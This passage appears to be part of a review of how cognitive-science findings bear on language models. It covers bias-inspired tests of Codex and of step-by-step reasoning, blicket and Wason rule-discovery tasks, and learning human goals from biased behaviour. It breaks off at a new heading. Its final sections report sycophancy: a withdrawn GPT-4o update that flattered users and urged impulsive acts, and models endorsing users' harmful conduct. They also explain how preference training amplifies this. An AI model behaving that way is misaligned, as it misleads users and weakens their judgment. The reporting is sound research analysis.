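Most studies of bias in models take the human result from an old paper and rewrite the questions as prompts, so a difference between models and people can come from the rewriting. In CogGym, a project that compared 50 models with people, Wu and colleagues instead describe each experiment in a single file that contains the instructions, questions and possible answers. A program turns this file into a web page for people and a prompt for models. An AI agent drafts the file, and a researcher compares the result with the original experiment and has the agent correct it until the two match. This takes about an hour per experiment.

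They also checked the human data by rerunning 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants, whose average answers matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.62 on the same experiments. So mistakes in the conversion and unreliable human data don't explain most of the gap between the model and people.

In a test for contamination, models saw the materials from an experiment and had to give the title of the paper it came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro named 29 of 175 correctly, and Claude Opus 4.7 named 5. Models didn't match people significantly better on the studies whose titles they came closer to naming. This is reassuring, but a model could have learned a study's results without being able to name the paper.

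Models might also differ from people because they reason better. Only 11 of the experiments reported how accurate people were. In those, people averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, which isn't a significant difference. Gemini also resembled people more in the experiments where it was more accurate. Eleven experiments are too few to rule this explanation out, especially for classic biases, where people often do badly. Most of the other experiments ask for judgments with no correct answer, such as how much someone is to blame for an accident.

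R² is a squared correlation, so a model could get a perfect score even if its answers were all 20 points too high or exactly the reverse of people's. Wu and colleagues therefore also measured the distance between the distributions of the model's and people's answers, where 0 is a perfect match. The best model scored 0.10 on text, while comparing one half of the human participants with the other gave 0.05.

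That result depended on asking the models to describe how a range of people would answer. When a model was just asked the same question repeatedly, it gave nearly the same answer each time, whereas people disagree with one another. Running one model many times is therefore a poor substitute for testing many people.

CogGym tests everyday reasoning about objects, causes and other people more than it tests the classic biases. It can't yet run experiments in which the next step depends on the previous answer. This excludes the rule-discovery games psychologists use to study confirmation bias, in which people choose their own tests of a hidden rule.

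## Using human findings to predict and repair model errors

A finding about human cognition helps engineers if it leads them to a fault that nobody had noticed in a model, or to a way of fixing one. Learning only that a model errs as people do is of little use to them. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that cognitive science can at least help testers think of problems that will be hard for models. The best evidence comes from researchers who used a finding about people to decide what to try on a model and then measured the result.

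### Using biases to look for bugs

Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, used human biases to look for errors in Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote computer programs. They took four biases, worked out what each might look like in a programmer, and changed Codex's instructions to trigger it.

Jones and Steinhardt tested Codex for attribute substitution, the human tendency to replace a hard question with an easier one. They started with simple arithmetic functions that Codex could already write, then asked it to give each function a misleading name, such as "product_plus_2" for one that adds its inputs. Its accuracy fell from 100% to about 4%, and in most cases it wrote the function that the name described.

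They used the same idea to find a more dangerous error. They asked Codex for programs that would delete a file only if it used every software package named in the prompt. With one or two packages, Codex was right 90% of the time. With three or more, at least 80% of its programs deleted files they should have kept, often because the programs checked for any one of the packages instead of all of them.

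The tests sometimes only loosely resembled the human biases that inspired them. To imitate the framing effect, Jones and Steinhardt put an irrelevant function before the request. Codex's accuracy fell from 33% to between 2% and 11%, and it usually copied the irrelevant function's last line. This is quite different from people preferring an outcome described as "200 saved" to the same outcome described as "400 dead". Someone thinking about Codex's training data could have devised the same test, since neighbouring functions in real programs often resemble each other. The biases were a good source of ideas for tests, but the study didn't compare them with other sources.

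### When thinking makes the answer worse

Reasoning step by step usually helps a model, so developers have made it the default in many systems. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for exceptions. They couldn't check every task, so they looked for ones on which people do worse when they put their thoughts into words, and tested models on six of them.

In the first task, a small network of letters generates strings. Participants see 15 of them and judge whether a new string follows the same rules. People can often do this without being able to explain how, and in some experiments looking for explicit rules makes them worse. The second task is recognising a face, which people do less well after describing it. In the third, participants learn labels for ten vehicles. One feature predicts the label for eight of them, and people who try to explain the labels tend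 to rely on that feature, even though each vehicle can be identified by its own licence plate.

The fourth task is spotting a contradiction between two statements, which people do less well after explaining how both could be true. The fifth is judging how much water a cup needs for the water to reach the rim at a certain tilt, where imagining the movement works better than reasoning in words. In the sixth, people saw 48 facts about four apartments, each fact for four seconds, and chose better after a distraction than after deliberating.

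OpenAI's GPT-4o did as follows:

| Task | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Letter strings | 87.5% correct | 64.4% correct |
| Faces | 64.0% correct | 51.2% correct |
| Vehicles with exceptions | 2.9 rounds to learn | 12.5 rounds to learn |
| Contradictions (largest set) | 53.2% correct | 93.9% correct |
| Tilted cups | 38% correct | 40% correct |
| Apartments (average) | 61% correct | 63% correct |

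Most other models also got worse on the first three tasks. Reasoning hurt seven of the eight models that Liu and colleagues could test with and without it on letter strings, all three on vehicles and all six on faces, though one of the drops on faces could be chance. On vehicles, GPT-4o stayed at about eight out of ten, the score that the tempting rule gives. On a subset of the letter strings, GPT-4o got 94.0% when it answered directly and about 62.5% when it reasoned. The o1-preview model, which always reasons, got 57.7% on the same subset, where guessing would give 50%. Reasoning therefore probably explains most of the gap between o1-preview and GPT-4o answering directly.

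The last three tasks gave mixed results. Reasoning helped GPT-4o a great deal with contradictions but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score by about 5 points on most of them. It made no significant difference to any model on the cup task. On the apartment task, it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 10 to 14 points.

Liu and colleagues explain the difference by asking why thinking hurts people's performance in each case. Language is a poor tool for describing faces, and explaining leads people to favour simple rules over arbitrary exceptions. A model that reasons in words has both problems. But the people in the contradiction study had no training in logic, whereas models have read a lot of it. Models have no experience of tilting cups, so they have no good intuition that verbal reasoning could disrupt. They can also look back at every fact about an apartment, which people can't.

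This is sensible, but it is much easier to say which difference mattered after seeing the results. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that they had to change the tasks for models, and that the changes may have removed the effect.

Other researchers have derived a new prediction from the explanation, which is a better sign that it is useful. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the idea that tests of implicit bias depend on the same kind of statistical learning as the letter strings. If so, reasoning should change a model's results on those tests too. Reasoning did reduce the bias, but only selectively, and the researchers found important limits to the theory.

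### Learning what turns on a machine

Psychologists study causal learning with a machine that turns on when a player puts the right objects, called "blickets", on it. Any blicket turns the machine on under an OR rule, while an AND rule requires all the blickets together. The player has to work out which objects are blickets and which rule applies.

Each of the four objects may or may not be a blicket, and there are two rules, so there are 2⁴ × 2 = 32 possible explanations. If a test cuts the number of explanations that fit the evidence from N₁ to N₂, the player gains log₂(N₁/N₂) bits of information. Going from 32 to 8 therefore gains 2 bits.

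A player who tries one object at a time will find the blickets quickly under an OR rule but see nothing happen under an AND rule with two blickets. Under the AND rule, the player can find them by putting everything on the machine and then leaving out one object at a time, because the machine turns off whenever the missing object is a blicket.

*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a text game. A simple program that always picked the most informative test solved both kinds of rule perfectly, in about the same number of moves. Language models did worse under AND rules, especially with eight objects. They improved when they received the program's test results instead of their own, but GPT-4o still did worse under AND. So the models chose poor tests and also misread good evidence.

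Adults have a similar bias. In earlier experiments, people saw evidence that a machine followed an AND rule, then saw ambiguous results with new objects. Four-year-olds applied the AND rule to the new objects, while adults tended to assume OR. Most models answered like the adults. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that models picked up the bias from text that adults wrote, which is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the training data.

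The researchers took their remedy from information theory, not from research on helping people overcome the bias. They had the model list many possible explanations, treated these as equally likely, and prompted the model to choose tests that would eliminate as many as possible. This significantly reduced the bias.

The human side of the comparison has since become less clear. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let adults choose their own tests. When the rule was AND, 34 of 51 adults identified both the objects and the rule, compared with 48 of 51 when it was OR. Under AND, 69% of these adults identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who only watched someone else's tests. Much of the adult error therefore came from having to learn from evidence someone else had chosen.

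Samiei and colleagues also gave six models 24 games of each kind. DeepSeek's ordinary chat model solved 1 AND game and 11 OR games, while GPT-5 solved 22 AND games and all 24 OR games. The bias had almost disappeared in GPT-5, the strongest model, so an engineer who assumed it from the older results on adults would have been wrong.

Most language models tested did not share another well-known human error in causal reasoning. Suppose a lamp stays dark only if its bulb is dead or the power is out, and each happens independently on 10% of days. If the lamp is dark, the chance that the bulb is dead is 0.1/0.19, or about 53%. If you then learn that the power is out, that chance should fall back to 10%, but people usually lower their estimate too little. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) compared more than 20 models with people on problems of this form. The models followed the stated causes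 more strictly, whereas people seemed to allow for causes that nobody had mentioned.

### Wason's rule-discovery task

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Suppose a player guesses "even numbers that go up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12, then 20, 22, 24. Wason says yes both times, so the player becomes confident in the guess even though it is wrong.

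A better test is 3, 7, 20, which doesn't fit the guess. Wason says yes to this too, so the guess must be wrong. If he then says no to 9, 5, 1, the player might guess "any three numbers in increasing order", which was Wason's rule.

Of Wason's 29 participants, 6 got the rule right the first time they announced one, and 21 got it eventually. The 6 had averaged 1.79 tests that contradicted their current guess for every test that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others. The others' preference for tests that fitted their guess is a form of confirmation bias.

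The name can be unfair. If the player had guessed "increasing numbers" and the real rule had been "even numbers that go up by two", then testing 3, 7, 20 would have disproved the guess, even though the sequence fits it. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that such tests are informative when the real rule is narrower than the guess. Wason's rule, however, was much broader than most people's guesses.

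Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave the task to eleven models, counting three Qwen3 models twice because they ran both with and without reasoning. Each model played 80 games. The rules, such as "all odd" or "contains a prime", were mostly broad. In each game, the model alternated between guessing the rule and testing three numbers, for 45 turns. It was told whether the numbers fitted the rule, but not whether its guess was right. A game counted as a success if the model named the rule at any point, even if it later guessed a different one.

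A second model turned each guess into a short program to check whether the next test fitted it. The researchers then calculated Wason's ratio across all the games:

ratio = ΣI / ΣC

Here I is the number of tests in a game that contradicted the model's guess and C is the number that fitted it, counting only tests before the first correct guess. With ordinary instructions, every model ran more tests that fitted its guess than contradicted it. Models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often. GPT-4o succeeded in only 9 of its 80 games, each time with its first guess, so its tests never led it to a correct rule.

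### Borrowing remedies from people

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two remedies that psychologists had developed for people. In Dual-Goal, the player looks for two rules at once, one for sets called "DAX" and one for all other sets, called "MED". A test that would have got a "no" now gets "MED", so it feels like a discovery instead of a failure. In Think-in-Opposites, the player picks a feature of the example, such as descending order, and tests numbers with the opposite feature.

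Averaged over the models, the results were:

| | Ordinary instructions | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful games with reasoning (%) | 42 | 55 | 57 |
| Successful games without reasoning (%) | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| Ratio with reasoning | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Ratio without reasoning | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The remedies raised success from 42% to 56% on average across the six reasoning models. Without reasoning, Think-in-Opposites helped a little and Dual-Goal did harm. Qwen3-32B succeeded in 26 games with ordinary instructions but in only 8 with Dual-Goal, and all 8 successes came on the first guess. Keeping track of two rules may be too much for a model that has to answer immediately.

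Averages also hide differences between rules. With Dual-Goal, Gemini 2.5 Pro's successes rose from 6 to 14 out of 15 on rules about positive and negative numbers, but fell from 13 to 8 on rules about odd and even numbers.

Turning on reasoning improved all three Qwen3 models without making them less biased. Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33% to 41% while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Reasoning may have helped the model draw better conclusions from its tests, but didn't lead it to choose tests that could prove it wrong. The human finding was useful to engineers here because anyone looking only at the success rate would have thought reasoning had fixed the problem.

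However, contradicting a guess more often doesn't always help. In a follow-up, the researchers gave three reasoning models a list of possible rules and only four tests. Think-in-Opposites raised Qwen3-14B's ratio from 0.87 to 1.91, but its success rate stayed at 79%. Jhaveri and colleagues think the game was too easy for the remedy to matter much. Or the remedy may mainly help models think of new rules, which the list made unnecessary.

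### Training the habit into a model

A remedy in the prompt has to be included every time, so Jhaveri and colleagues also tried training it into the model. They recorded the tests a model chose under Think-in-Opposites, then trained the same model to make those choices with ordinary instructions. On new rules, Qwen3-32B rose from 41% to 64%. The smaller Qwen3-8B rose from 21% to 35%, a gain that narrowly missed statistical significance.

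They then tried the trained models on other problems. On a version of the blicket game, Qwen3-32B improved from 57% to 77%, while Qwen3-8B barely changed. The untrained Qwen3-32B scored even higher, 86%, when its instructions included Think-in-Opposites.

The other problems were from mathematics competitions, and the models had up to five more attempts after a wrong answer. On these, the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, gained more, going from 33% to 60% on one set and from 30% to 40% on another. Qwen3-32B gained 7 and 2 percentage points, and neither gain was statistically significant.

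It is impressive that practice at a number game helped with anything else, but the cause is uncertain. The researchers didn't test a model on mathematics after training it on an equal number of ordinary games. A model might also learn from such training to use feedback over many turns, whether or not it looks for opposites.

### When human findings carry over

In these studies, human findings predicted a model's errors best when the model shared the cause of the human error. Both people and models have trouble with faces when they reason in words, but only people have trouble with apartments because of a short memory. As Griffiths argued, machines often don't have human limits, so an engineer should first ask which limit caused the human result. That requires a theory of the error, and psychologists still disagree about what causes many biases.

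The format of the human experiment also affects how well its results predict a model's behavior. Results from adults who watched a blicket machine did not reliably predict how adults who operated it would behave, so there is little reason to expect them to do so for a model that operates it.

A remedy also works only if the model can carry it out. Think-in-Opposites raised success on the blicket game by 9 points on average in reasoning models and by almost nothing in the others. Remedies also have less effect on models that already make few errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the Wason study, gained only 5 points from either remedy.

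The remedies that worked were also for tasks in which the model got reliable feedback. A player who tests 3, 7, 20 finds out immediately whether the guess was wrong. A model that sets a marketing budget after seeing an irrelevant number gets no such feedback, which may be one reason telling models to restate the numbers did little to reduce anchoring.

### Would trial and error have worked as well?

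Liu and colleagues checked whether using psychology had helped them find worse failures than they would have found by chance. They took 378 earlier comparisons of models with and without step-by-step reasoning, and repeatedly drew 50 at random to match the 50 results from their six tasks. In 100,000 draws, the average drop in performance was never larger than theirs, and only 11 draws had at least as many results in which reasoning hurt performance.

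This is good evidence that psychology beats picking benchmarks at random, though it is weaker than it looks. The 50 results came from only six tasks, so they aren't 50 independent successes. The earlier comparisons also weren't meant to find failures, and a tester looking for them would probably have done better than chance without any psychology.

Ordinary benchmarking has found cases where reasoning makes models worse. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that extended reasoning helps models understand what a speaker means but can make them worse at trick questions about physics. *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that on simple operations with letters, reasoning hurt one model and made almost no difference to another. These results didn't depend on findings about humans, but they don't show how many tasks a tester would have to try before finding a drop as large as the one on letter strings.

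The case for psychology is weaker when it comes to fixing errors. The Think-in-Opposites prompt tells the model to test numbers that "both confirm and contradict" its current idea. An engineer who had read a few failed games could have written that sentence, and Jhaveri and colleagues didn't test it on its own. They did test a fix that involved no psychology. Training Qwen3-8B on the ordinary games of the larger Qwen3-32B raised its success from 21% to 44%. Training it on the larger model's Think-in-Opposites games raised it to 59%, so the remedy from human research added 15 points to the result of a standard engineering method.

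None of these studies ran a fair test, which would give two teams the same model and the same number of trials but let only one use the psychological literature. Trial and error would probably find most of the fixes, because a program can try thousands of prompts and keep whichever scores best. But the program needs a task and a way to score the answers, and in the Wason study both came from a psychologist who was studying people in 1960.

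## Learning goals from people who reason imperfectly

Even a machine that reasons nothing like a person needs goals. People find it hard to write down exactly what they want, so developers often have machines learn goals from what people choose, say or rate. Because people make mistakes when they choose and rate, a machine with no biases of its own can still learn the wrong goal. This can happen even if artificial minds differ greatly from ours, since the errors come from the people they learn from.

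### From choices to values

Reward inference, or working out what someone wants from their behaviour, requires an assumption about how choices depend on values. The usual one is the noisily rational model, in which people choose better options more often but not always:

P(a) = exp(αV(a)) / Σ exp(αV(b))

P(a) is the probability of choosing option a, V(a) is its value to the person, and the sum runs over all options b. When α is 0, the person chooses at random, and as α grows, the person chooses the best option more often. With two options and α = 1, someone who values one option 2 units more than the other chooses it about 88% of the time. A machine can use the same formula to infer values from choices. If it observes someone choosing an option 88% of the time, it infers a difference of ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. Random slips have little effect on the estimate because they average out over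 many choices.

Systematic errors in people's choices don't average out. Suppose a donut is worth 3 units to someone and a healthy lunch is worth 5, but the lunch's benefits come later and impatience halves their perceived value when the person chooses. The person compares 3 with 2.5 and picks the donut about 62% of the time. A machine that assumes people are rational apart from random errors would infer that the donut is worth 0.5 units more, when the lunch is worth 2 units more. Observing a thousand more choices would only make the machine more confident in its mistake. If it accounted for the halving and was given the donut's value of 3, it could infer that the lunch's perceived value was 2.5 and its actual value was 5.

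Correcting for the wrong bias can be just as harmful. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. Most people would attribute this to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. A machine that attributed it to impatience instead might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night for its own sake. The example ends jokingly, with the machine deleting the unfinished draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

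### Impatience and false beliefs

One solution is to write the known biases into the model of the person. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for impatience and false beliefs. They kept the noisily rational rule for choosing but multiplied the value of a reward that is d steps away by

1 / (1 + kd)

where k measures impatience. Take k = 1 and count in days. Someone offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow compares 100 with 55 and takes the $100. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31, the same person compares about 3.2 with 3.4 and prefers to wait. When the thirtieth day comes, the person changes their mind and takes the $100.

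People don't always foresee such reversals. In one of the researchers' examples, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, which passes a donut shop, and gives in to temptation when she gets close. Beth has similar tastes but knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Alice's walk would make little sense if she were rational, because another branch of the donut shop was nearer to where she started. A program that allows for impatience can infer that she values the café more than the donuts, because she set off towards it, but not by enough to resist them when she is close.

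Beth may also have taken the detour because she wanted noodles and didn't know that the noodle shop along the way was closed. The program gives a probability to each combination of preferences, beliefs and impatience, so it can report that several explanations fit her walk.

In the most telling test, the program was given three episodes in which someone ate at the donut shop twice and the café once. It put the probability that the person preferred the café at 0.59, whereas a version that did not allow for impatience inferred a preference for donuts. Evans and colleagues showed the same episodes to 50 people, and 54% said the person preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this result is compatible with an even split and is only weak evidence that people look past the more frequent choice. In another experiment, 120 participants had already seen signs that the person liked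 the café. The explanations they found most plausible involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

The program could find only the biases its designers had included. Evans and colleagues also judged it against other people's guesses about the walker, but called for a better standard because those guesses might be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann later proved that no amount of observation can provide that standard.

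### Three explanations of the same choices

Imagine someone who always picks A over B. There are at least three explanations:

| | Value of A | Value of B | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 1 | 0 | Takes the more valuable option |
| Minimiser | 0 | 1 | Takes the less valuable option |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Takes A whatever it is worth |

Each explanation predicts that the person will pick A every time, so observing more choices can't show which one is correct. But a machine designed to help the person needs to know, because it should supply A to the maximiser and B to the minimiser. The person who picks A out of habit has no preference between them.

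Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is general. They use R for a person's goals, π for the person's behaviour in every situation, and p for the planner, which is whatever turns the goals into behaviour, including all the person's biases. An explanation fits if

p(R) = π

For any behaviour π and any goals, some planner p would produce that behaviour from those goals, because p can be a planner that produces π whatever the goals are. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no goals. Without further assumptions, a machine also can't do much to limit its worst-case shortfall. Whatever it does, there are goals for which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest shortfall possible.

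Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Surprisingly, that doesn't help in choosing between explanations of a person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation that fits has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The three explanations in the table need only that program and a few extra lines. The creature of habit, for example, needs an instruction to ignore the goals.

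The explanation we would recognise as correct has to contain much more, including what the person really wants and a precise description of each bias. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which irrelevant digits changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct explanation would have to include that difference and thousands like it. Choosing the shortest program would therefore favour one of the three crude explanations.

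Even if the correct explanation of a person's behaviour were short, we couldn't tell the person's goals from their exact opposites by choosing the simplest explanation. A second explanation could reverse all the goals and assume a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever goals it receives. The two changes cancel out, so both explanations predict the same behaviour. Written as a program, the second is longer by little more than two minus signs.

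Armstrong and Mindermann prove that short but wrong explanations exist, provided that the programming language is a reasonable one. They conjecture that the correct explanation is longer, and support this with examples. The argument about reversed goals doesn't depend on that conjecture, and it is enough to show that a preference for simplicity won't find the right goals.

### What has to be assumed

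People constantly work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they didn't get from observation alone. These are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For example, assuming that people usually pursue their own goals fairly well rules out the minimiser. It doesn't rule out the creature of habit, who has no goals to fail at, so a machine would also need to assume that people care about some of the things they repeatedly choose.

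Research on biases also needs assumptions of this kind, as the dispute over the Linda problem showed. Psychologists can measure how much an irrelevant price changes someone's offer for a bottle of wine, but to call this a bias, they need to assume that the person doesn't want the price to matter.

Knowing how someone reaches a decision can help reveal their goals. In another of the paper's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and bets against Bob. She may want his money and have worked out that he probably has weaker cards. Or she may want to please him by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that he will win. She makes the same bet in both cases, but her reasoning is different. Research on mental processes might therefore settle questions that research on choices can't, though someone would still have to establish which brain activity represents money and which represents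 Bob.

Resource-rational analysis offers another source of assumptions, since it treats many errors as the result of using limited computation sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that it could in theory show which planners to expect. They object that the method would have to assume people's goals roughly amount to reproductive success, which they don't. This objection is strongest against researchers who explain a bias by how it helped our ancestors. A researcher who sets people a problem, pays them for correct answers and studies how long they think about it doesn't need to infer their goal from evolution.

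Another possibility, which Keswani and colleagues suggest, is to ask people to explain their choices, starting with narrow tasks so that there are fewer considerations to learn. This also relies on an assumption, that people's explanations are more trustworthy than their choices. The assumption needs testing for each task, because people's judgments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

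A machine that learns people's goals from their behaviour has a further problem if it can also influence that behaviour. Suppose a shopping assistant shows someone a manipulative advert and the person buys the product. If the assistant assumes that purchases are rational, it will treat the sale as evidence that the person wanted the product. It needs some model of how people make mistakes to distinguish manipulation from good service.

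### Learning the biases from data

Engineers usually prefer to learn a complicated pattern from data rather than write it down, and Shah and colleagues tried this with biases. They made two kinds of assumption to get around the theorem. In both of their methods, they assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. In the first, they used 7,000 tasks with known goals to learn how the person plans, then inferred the goals in 1,000 others. In the second, they had no known goals, so they assumed that the person was close to rational and adjusted from there.

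The "people" were programs that moved around small mazes with seven squares that were good or bad to reach. Some were impatient, some looked only a few steps ahead, and others were too confident or too cautious about the risk of slipping. Each type also had a noisy version. The researchers scored a method by how much reward a perfect planner would get if it pursued the goals the method had inferred. These are some of the results, as a percentage of the maximum:

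| Simulated person | Assume rational | Assume noisily rational | Learn the biases from known goals | Assume rational, exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 98.1 |
| Impatient | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 96.1 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 97.5 |
| Noisy | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 8.7 |
| Noisy and impatient | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 47.7 |
| Average of all 12 types | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 71.9 |

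Like Alice, the impatient type in the table doesn't foresee its own temptation. The first three methods use a neural network that only approximates planning, and the last uses an exact calculation.

Learning the biases gave the best average, and the method without known goals was close behind at 86.4%. But that method scored 2.6% when it didn't start from the assumption that people are nearly rational, much as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

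The exact calculation did better than the neural network whenever its assumptions were roughly right. For a rational person, it scored 98.1%, while the best network in the table scored 87.3%. Shah and colleagues therefore concluded that approximate planning lost more than learning biases gained. They recommended combining learning with what is already known about human biases, and wrote that if we knew all the biases in advance, it would certainly be better to use them.

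Another result in the table should worry enthusiasts for bias research. The exact planner did not account for impatience or overconfidence, yet it scored 96% or more for people who had one of those biases and made no random errors. It did badly when people made random errors, because it did not account for those either. Shah and colleagues suggest that the planner coped with bias because even biased people usually ended up at the best square in the maze, so it could identify that square without an accurate model of their route. Many real decisions aren't like that. A smoker who wants to quit, for example, may never do so. The experiment also involved no real people.

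Biases can even make goals easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone near a dangerous hole, with one reward above it and another below. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so an observer can't tell which one that is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the preferred reward, but an observer can infer the preference from this only if they know the person is an optimist.

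People also improve with practice, so an observer can mistake their early errors for preferences. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a machine that watches someone still learning to act well. They prove that some methods can recover the person's goals under certain assumptions about how the person learns, and that no such guarantee is possible in other settings.

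### Raters who prefer agreement

Today's language models learn from human judgment on a much larger scale. People compare two responses, y and y′, and developers train a reward model to predict which they will prefer. A common formula is

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

where r is the reward a response receives. This is the noisily rational model with two options and α = 1. It treats a rater's systematic errors as facts about which response is better, just as it did with the donut.

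Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them when they are wrong, is the best-studied problem that can result from learning goals this way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that the company released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, the kind of verdict that Kahneman-Tversky Optimization also learns from. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes weakened its main reward signal. Some testers had thought the model seemed slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, but users rated it well in trials, and OpenAI released it.

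The problem extended beyond one update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where voters had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. Forum voters may be harsher than most people, but the models also endorsed 47% of a set of actions involving things like deception or harm.

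In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Those who talked to a sycophantic version felt about 25% more in the right than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one, and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, people also rated sycophantic responses as better and trusted the sycophantic models more. Developers who train on such ratings would reward advice that makes people worse at judging their own behaviour.

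### How much of it comes from raters?

The obvious explanation is that raters like being agreed with and models learn to oblige. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested it on three large collections of human ratings. A language model graded how agreeable each response was, and the researchers compared the responses people preferred with those they rejected:

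| Collection | Preferred response more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

These gaps are small, and many come from cases where the user was right and the model should have agreed. They also vary widely between collections. The gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment when users made invalid moral claims or gave a mistaken account of a personal conflict. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the simple explanation that raters love flattery is too broad.

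A small bias in the ratings can still have a large effect on the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how. Training makes a response more or less likely according to its reward:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(βr(y))

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the model gave response y before this stage, π(y) is the probability afterwards, and β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards.

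Suppose a model agrees with a certain false claim 20% of the time, and raters prefer agreement to correction in 60% of comparisons. This is close to the rate in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, where the more agreeable response won 59% of comparisons, excluding ties. The difference in reward is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power of β. With β = 1, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.375, and the model agrees 27% of the time. With stronger training, at β = 5, it agrees 65% of the time. If raters had preferred correction by the same margin, training at β = 5 would have cut agreement to about 3%.

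A few flattering answers that nearly all raters dislike can outweigh many that raters slightly prefer, because the strength of preferences matters as well as their number. If the probability P that raters prefer agreement to correction is 60% in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% in the tenth, the average of ln(P/(1 − P)) is negative and the reward favours correction.

Shapira and colleagues also measured rewards directly. They took many questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's, and for each one generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They then scored the responses with publicly available reward models. The responses that agreed with the user got the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring of several responses made a model more sycophantic, and the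 effect grew with the number of responses. On the rest, it made the model less sycophantic.

Perfect raters wouldn't eliminate sycophancy, because it has other sources. Many developers now use language models as judges. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues instructed a judge to emphasise values such as empathy and social harmony, a small model trained on its judgments agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with those values played down. Putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average across 14 models, without additional training. These effects aren't directly comparable with the gaps in the ratings.

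Psychology could help with the part that comes from raters, because the remedy depends on why they favour agreement. They may like responses that seem kind to the user, or they may share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues point out that if shared mistaken beliefs are important, the bias should be strongest when the same person writes the question and rates the responses. Hiring separate raters would then reduce it. Chatbot Arena's voters do rate responses to their own questions, which fits its large gap on invalid moral claims, but the collections differ in too many other ways for this to be conclusive. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes checking for a different bias, which depends on the rater's state rather than on whether a response agrees with the user.

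Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a false claim, without changing the ratings. It is the smallest change that stops training from increasing sycophancy. But it requires a reliable way to detect false claims and agreement with them, and they haven't tested whether it preserves the other benefits of training.

### Models that expect people to be rational

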